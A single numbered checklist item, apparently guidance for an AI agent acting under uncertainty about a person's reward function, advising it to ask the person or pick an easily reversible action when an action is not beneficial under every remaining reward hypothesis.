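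6. Does the proposed action help the person under every reward function still in play? If not, ask the person, or choose something that is easy to undo.
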